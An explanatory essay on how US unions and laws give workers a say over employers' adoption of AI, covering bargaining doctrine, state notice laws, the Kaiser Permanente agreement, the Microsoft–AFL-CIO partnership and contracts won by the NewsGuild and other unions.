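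A union that bargains with only one company also has a harder time winning good terms. An insurer that accepts costly limits on AI must compete with others that haven't accepted any. The AMPTP's contracts bind all the major studios, so none gains an advantage over the others by escaping the AI rules.

Kochan and colleagues contrasted this with Europe, where unions have more members and often bargain for whole industries. Works councils, which are elected bodies that represent a company's employees, are also common in Germany and the Scandinavian countries. In most of these countries, employers must consult the council before they introduce technology that affects the workforce, though this does not give the council a veto. A clerk at a German insurer can therefore have a representative in the discussion without joining a union.

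### The decision and its effects

US bargaining law distinguishes an employer's decision from its effects. Suppose a unionised insurer plans to replace 40 claims clerks with an AI system. The insurer must bargain over the effects, such as severance and retraining. If it also had to bargain over the decision, the union could propose alternatives before anyone lost a job, such as a system that drafts letters for the clerks to check. A union that can bargain only over effects has much less influence, because the company has already decided.

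Kochan and colleagues wrote that early decisions about technology are not mandatory subjects of bargaining, so a union can negotiate over them only if the employer agrees. Adam Seth Litwin, the Cornell scholar whose account of the writers' deal they used, similarly wrote in his New York Times essay that an employer asked to discuss AI can simply reply, "No, thanks."

The law does not clearly settle whether employers must bargain over replacing union members with AI. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before giving its union maintenance workers' jobs to an outside contractor. The company still needed the same work and wanted it done more cheaply. Kyriakoudes (2024), in *Securing Workers' Futures*, argues that replacing union members with AI is a new form of subcontracting, and that employers should have to bargain over it for the same reason.

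Employers can answer with *First National Maintenance* (1981), in which the Court held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business, even though union members lose their jobs. Later rulings have depended largely on the employer's motive. An employer must bargain over a change it makes to cut labour costs, but not over a change in the direction of the business. A retailer that uses AI to produce the same product descriptions as its staff did, at lower cost, resembles the company in *Fibreboard*, while a manufacturer that uses AI to invent a new product does not. Many employers will have both motives, and the Supreme Court's rulings do not make clear whether they must bargain.

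Kochan and colleagues therefore overstated the legal obstacle, although it is real in practice. As of early 2026, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces bargaining law, had not ruled on layoffs caused by AI. SAG-AFTRA tried to raise the issue in May 2025 by filing a charge that Llama Productions, a video game company, should have bargained before it replaced human workers with AI. Other unions have withdrawn new kinds of cases because they fear that President Trump's appointees to the board would set a bad precedent.

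The board can also change how easily a union loses its right to bargain. In December 2024 it decided that an employer may change working conditions without bargaining only if the union has specifically given up its right to bargain over them (OnLabor 2024). The ruling overturned a looser standard from the first Trump administration, and a new majority could restore it. Even if the board accepted Kyriakoudes's argument in full, employers would only have to negotiate, and only with workers who already had a union.

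### Notice laws and advisory boards

For other workers, Kochan has proposed a law requiring employers to give notice before they deploy AI, which would give workers time to object, retrain or organise. He has also proposed mandatory employee advisory boards, which would be the nearest American equivalent to works councils.

The December 2023 paper was more cautious. It suggested that companies without a union could set up standing task forces, drawn from a cross-section of staff, to review plans for AI before adopting them. The authors called it "an open question" how nonunion workers could get the retraining, severance and other protections that unions negotiate. Advisory boards would also raise a legal problem, because federal law restricts employer-controlled bodies that deal with management over working conditions. Congress passed that restriction to stop companies from creating sham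 unions.

No US law appears to require either remedy in the form Kochan proposed. Several states have passed notice laws, but these mainly concern AI that makes decisions about workers. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a general move towards telling workers when AI guides hiring, promotion and firing. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Colorado's law, signed on 14 May 2026, requires employers to give notice before using such a tool and to make a further disclosure after a decision that goes against the worker. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

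Connecticut's law followed on 27 May and takes effect on 1 October 2027. LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* says the notice must identify the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. A Connecticut insurer will have to tell its clerks if software plays a substantial part in deciding whom to dismiss. The duty does not cover a system that simply takes over the clerks' work, the kind of change Hollywood's writers feared.

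California nearly adopted a stricter rule. Its "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required employers to give written notice at least 30 days before first using an automated system for decisions such as discipline, as Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* explained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 because he considered it unfocused and overly broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reported that lawmakers were trying again with revised bills.

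Legislators in Washington State tried to remove the legal obstacle for public employees only, with House Bill 1622, which would have required public employers to bargain over the decision to adopt AI. April Sims, president of the state's labour council, told GeekWire that agencies already had to bargain over changes to wages, hours and working conditions, but did so after implementation (*AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers weigh new rules*). A 2002 state law prohibits bargaining over technology for some state employees. The bill failed in 2025 and again in February 2026. AWC, which represents the state's cities, opposed it alongside other public employers and technology companies, according to AWC's *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026).

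### Four stages, and a trial at Kaiser Permanente

Kochan's other proposal concerns when workers should have a say. The December 2023 paper divides the introduction of a technology into four stages:

1. **Defining the problem.** Workers help decide what the technology is for.
2. **Design.** They help shape both the tool and the way work changes around it.
3. **Training.** They learn the skills they need to use it.
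4. **Fair transition.** Those whose jobs it affects receive compensation or help in moving to other work.

One company in the interviews was testing generative AI on a customer service task that staff took in turns and generally disliked. Workers involved at the first stage could suggest a task like that one for AI. If the company consulted them only at the third stage, it might already have bought a system to monitor their calls. In a separate study cited in the paper, call centre workers liked AI tools that helped them serve customers but disliked those that monitored and controlled their work.

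Strong pressures discourage consulting workers early. An investor told Kochan and colleagues that the vast majority of AI development the investor saw was meant to replace labour. Someone at a large developer said that working with employees on design takes time, and "there's just no time." The Hollywood contracts do little to counter these pressures beyond their periodic meetings.

Kaiser Permanente has tried to involve workers at all four stages. Kochan presented the scheme to leaders of its union alliance in the autumn of 2024 and to a joint committee of managers and union leaders that December. He and two colleagues then observed the negotiations. The resulting agreement shows that the scheme can work as a basis for bargaining, though the trial was not independent because Kochan had helped promote the scheme.

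Seventeen union representatives and seventeen managers spent more than 150 hours on the subject in 2025. They disagreed mainly about how early workers should be involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when someone first identifies a problem that AI might solve. Some managers thought workers could realistically join only when the company was planning how to introduce a tool. One warned that "inception" was so hard to define that the word would lead to grievances.

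The word does not appear in the final text. Under the agreement, employee input will form part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss major projects and make recommendations, but it cannot block projects. The unions repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that this might not be feasible. The company must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. But Kochan and colleagues write in their 2026 report that the statement of shared values at the start of the agreement contains no clear, enforceable guardrails.

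Few employers start from Kaiser's position. Kaiser and its unions had worked in partnership since 1997, and an existing agreement already protected workers against layoffs caused by new technology, so the negotiators could work on design without settling job security first. Even so, wage talks broke down after the parties agreed on the AI terms, and there were two strikes. In March 2026 the parties added the AI agreement to each local contract. Unions elsewhere could borrow the four stages, but many would first have to win the job security that Kaiser's workers already had.

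### Microsoft and the AFL-CIO

A partnership announced in December 2023 was meant to give workers a voice with a company that develops AI. Microsoft signed it with the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America. Microsoft agreed to share information about developments in AI, and the unions agreed to put Microsoft's developers in touch with workers. Both sides also agreed to explore policies to give workers the skills they need.

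According to New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* (2024), Microsoft also pledged to stay neutral when employees try to form a union. That pledge could matter more than the meetings, because workers who organise can negotiate a binding contract. In the spring of 2025, the Communications Workers achieved some of their goals on AI in bargaining with Microsoft. Those goals included privacy protections and training before an employer introduces AI.

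The visible results of union partnerships with AI companies are mostly in education. Kochan and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AFL-CIO and several unions had joint programs with Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI companies to teach members about AI and share ideas for tools that would improve their jobs. They did not name a Microsoft product that had changed as a result. The Microsoft partnership gives unions access to a developer, which the Hollywood contracts do not, but its published terms give workers no right to refuse a product or be paid for their contribution to it.

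### A method, or unusual leverage

Litwin is more hopeful than Kochan about what other unions can learn from Hollywood. He thinks the writers showed white-collar workers how to accept that a technology is coming and bargain for a share of the gains. He traces this approach to two older agreements. In 1950 the United Mine Workers encouraged the mechanisation of large mines in return for a share of the proceeds for miners and retirees. In 1960 the west coast dockworkers' leader, Harry Bridges, accepted shipping containers in return for wage and job guarantees for most workers and generous benefits for those who lost their jobs.

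The writers' deal fits this pattern better than their opening demands did. Litwin says that the guild apparently never sought an outright ban on tools such as ChatGPT, but it did at first propose a ban on AI-written scripts. Resistance can also succeed. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the east coast, has since won a contract that prohibits fully automated technology. Its success suggests that a union's choice of method matters less than how much damage it can do by stopping work.

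Hollywood's unions had unusual power of this kind because two of them were on strike at once, and the same companies needed both to resume production. Litwin accepts that the studios' own worries about copyright probably helped the guild too. An insurer doesn't have that worry about its claims letters. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in Tech Brew's *The WGA contract could be a blueprint for workers* that it might be too early to say how well such rules would apply in other industries.

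Thomas Malone, the MIT professor whom the Boston Globe interviewed alongside Kochan, pointed out that a union may get a good deal for its members, but the deal does not reach workers who have no union. Litwin's essay does not solve that problem. Other negotiators can cite the writers' contract as a precedent, but it does not legally bind employers who did not sign it.

### What other unions have won

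Some unions had bargained over technology before the writers did. Charter, a publication about the workplace, describes a 2018 contract won by UNITE HERE, the hospitality workers' union, that required employers to share information and discuss technological changes in advance. It also provided severance, retraining and placement in new jobs for workers displaced by technology. These terms do not contradict Kochan's remark that the writers' language was new, because they cover notice and job loss, while the writers' clauses define how AI text affects pay and credit.

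UNITE HERE's Las Vegas affiliate, the Culinary Union, built on this approach in late 2023. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports in *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs* that casino workers who lose their jobs to "technology or AI" receive $2,000 for each year of service. Employers must also bargain in good faith over any decision to introduce AI, which federal law may not require. The deal came soon after the writers', but its terms draw more directly on the union's own 2018 contract.

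Article 72 also had little influence on the Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS, because the two sides settled before the writers did. The contract requires advance notice of technological changes, creates a joint committee to review them, and gives union members any new work that replaces their old tasks.

Hollywood's AI terms have spread most clearly to video games, where SAG-AFTRA also represents the performers. The contract they ratified in 2025, after a strike of nearly a year, requires informed consent and disclosure for digital replicas, much as the film and television contract does. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. Film and television actors gained a related protection only in 2026, so the video game contract may have influenced theirs in turn.

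Journalists have probably gone furthest in spreading AI terms from one employer to another. The NewsGuild, which represents newsroom staff, had 85 to 90 contracts with AI language by July 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *Union Contracts Emerge as One of Workers' Strongest AI Protections* (2026). Its president, Jon Schleuss, praised the writers' contract in 2023 as "a really good first step". But he told Tech Brew that the guild spreads good terms by copying them from one newsroom to the next. One of his aims, that journalists be allowed but not required to use AI, resembles a clause in the writers' contract. Others, such as ethical guidelines, come from journalism's own concerns.

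The NewsGuild also has a partial answer to company-by-company bargaining. It still has to win each contract separately, but a newsroom that negotiates later can start from wording that another publisher has accepted. By late 2025 the guild was campaigning for common standards, including consent before anyone uses journalists' work to train AI, and no layoffs or pay cuts because of AI. Campaigning for these standards does not put them in contracts, and the number of contracts with AI language does not show how strong that language is.

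There is much less evidence that nonunion companies have adopted any of these terms. The wage formula in the Treaty of Detroit spread partly because nonunion companies felt pressure to match it, but few employers in finance or insurance face a union today. In 2026 Kochan and colleagues wrote that nonunion employers could adapt Kaiser's methods, but questioned whether workers' input would have influence without "some means of exercising collective voice". They noted that companies may ask staff how to make a system work without giving them a say in what it is for.

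Some workers without a union contract are trying other channels. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, an advocacy group, has set up worker councils to help shape its AI products. One product, Ask Aya, explains domestic workers' rights and coaches workers for conversations with their employers. It may help a cleaner or carer ask for better terms, but the employer has no duty to negotiate.
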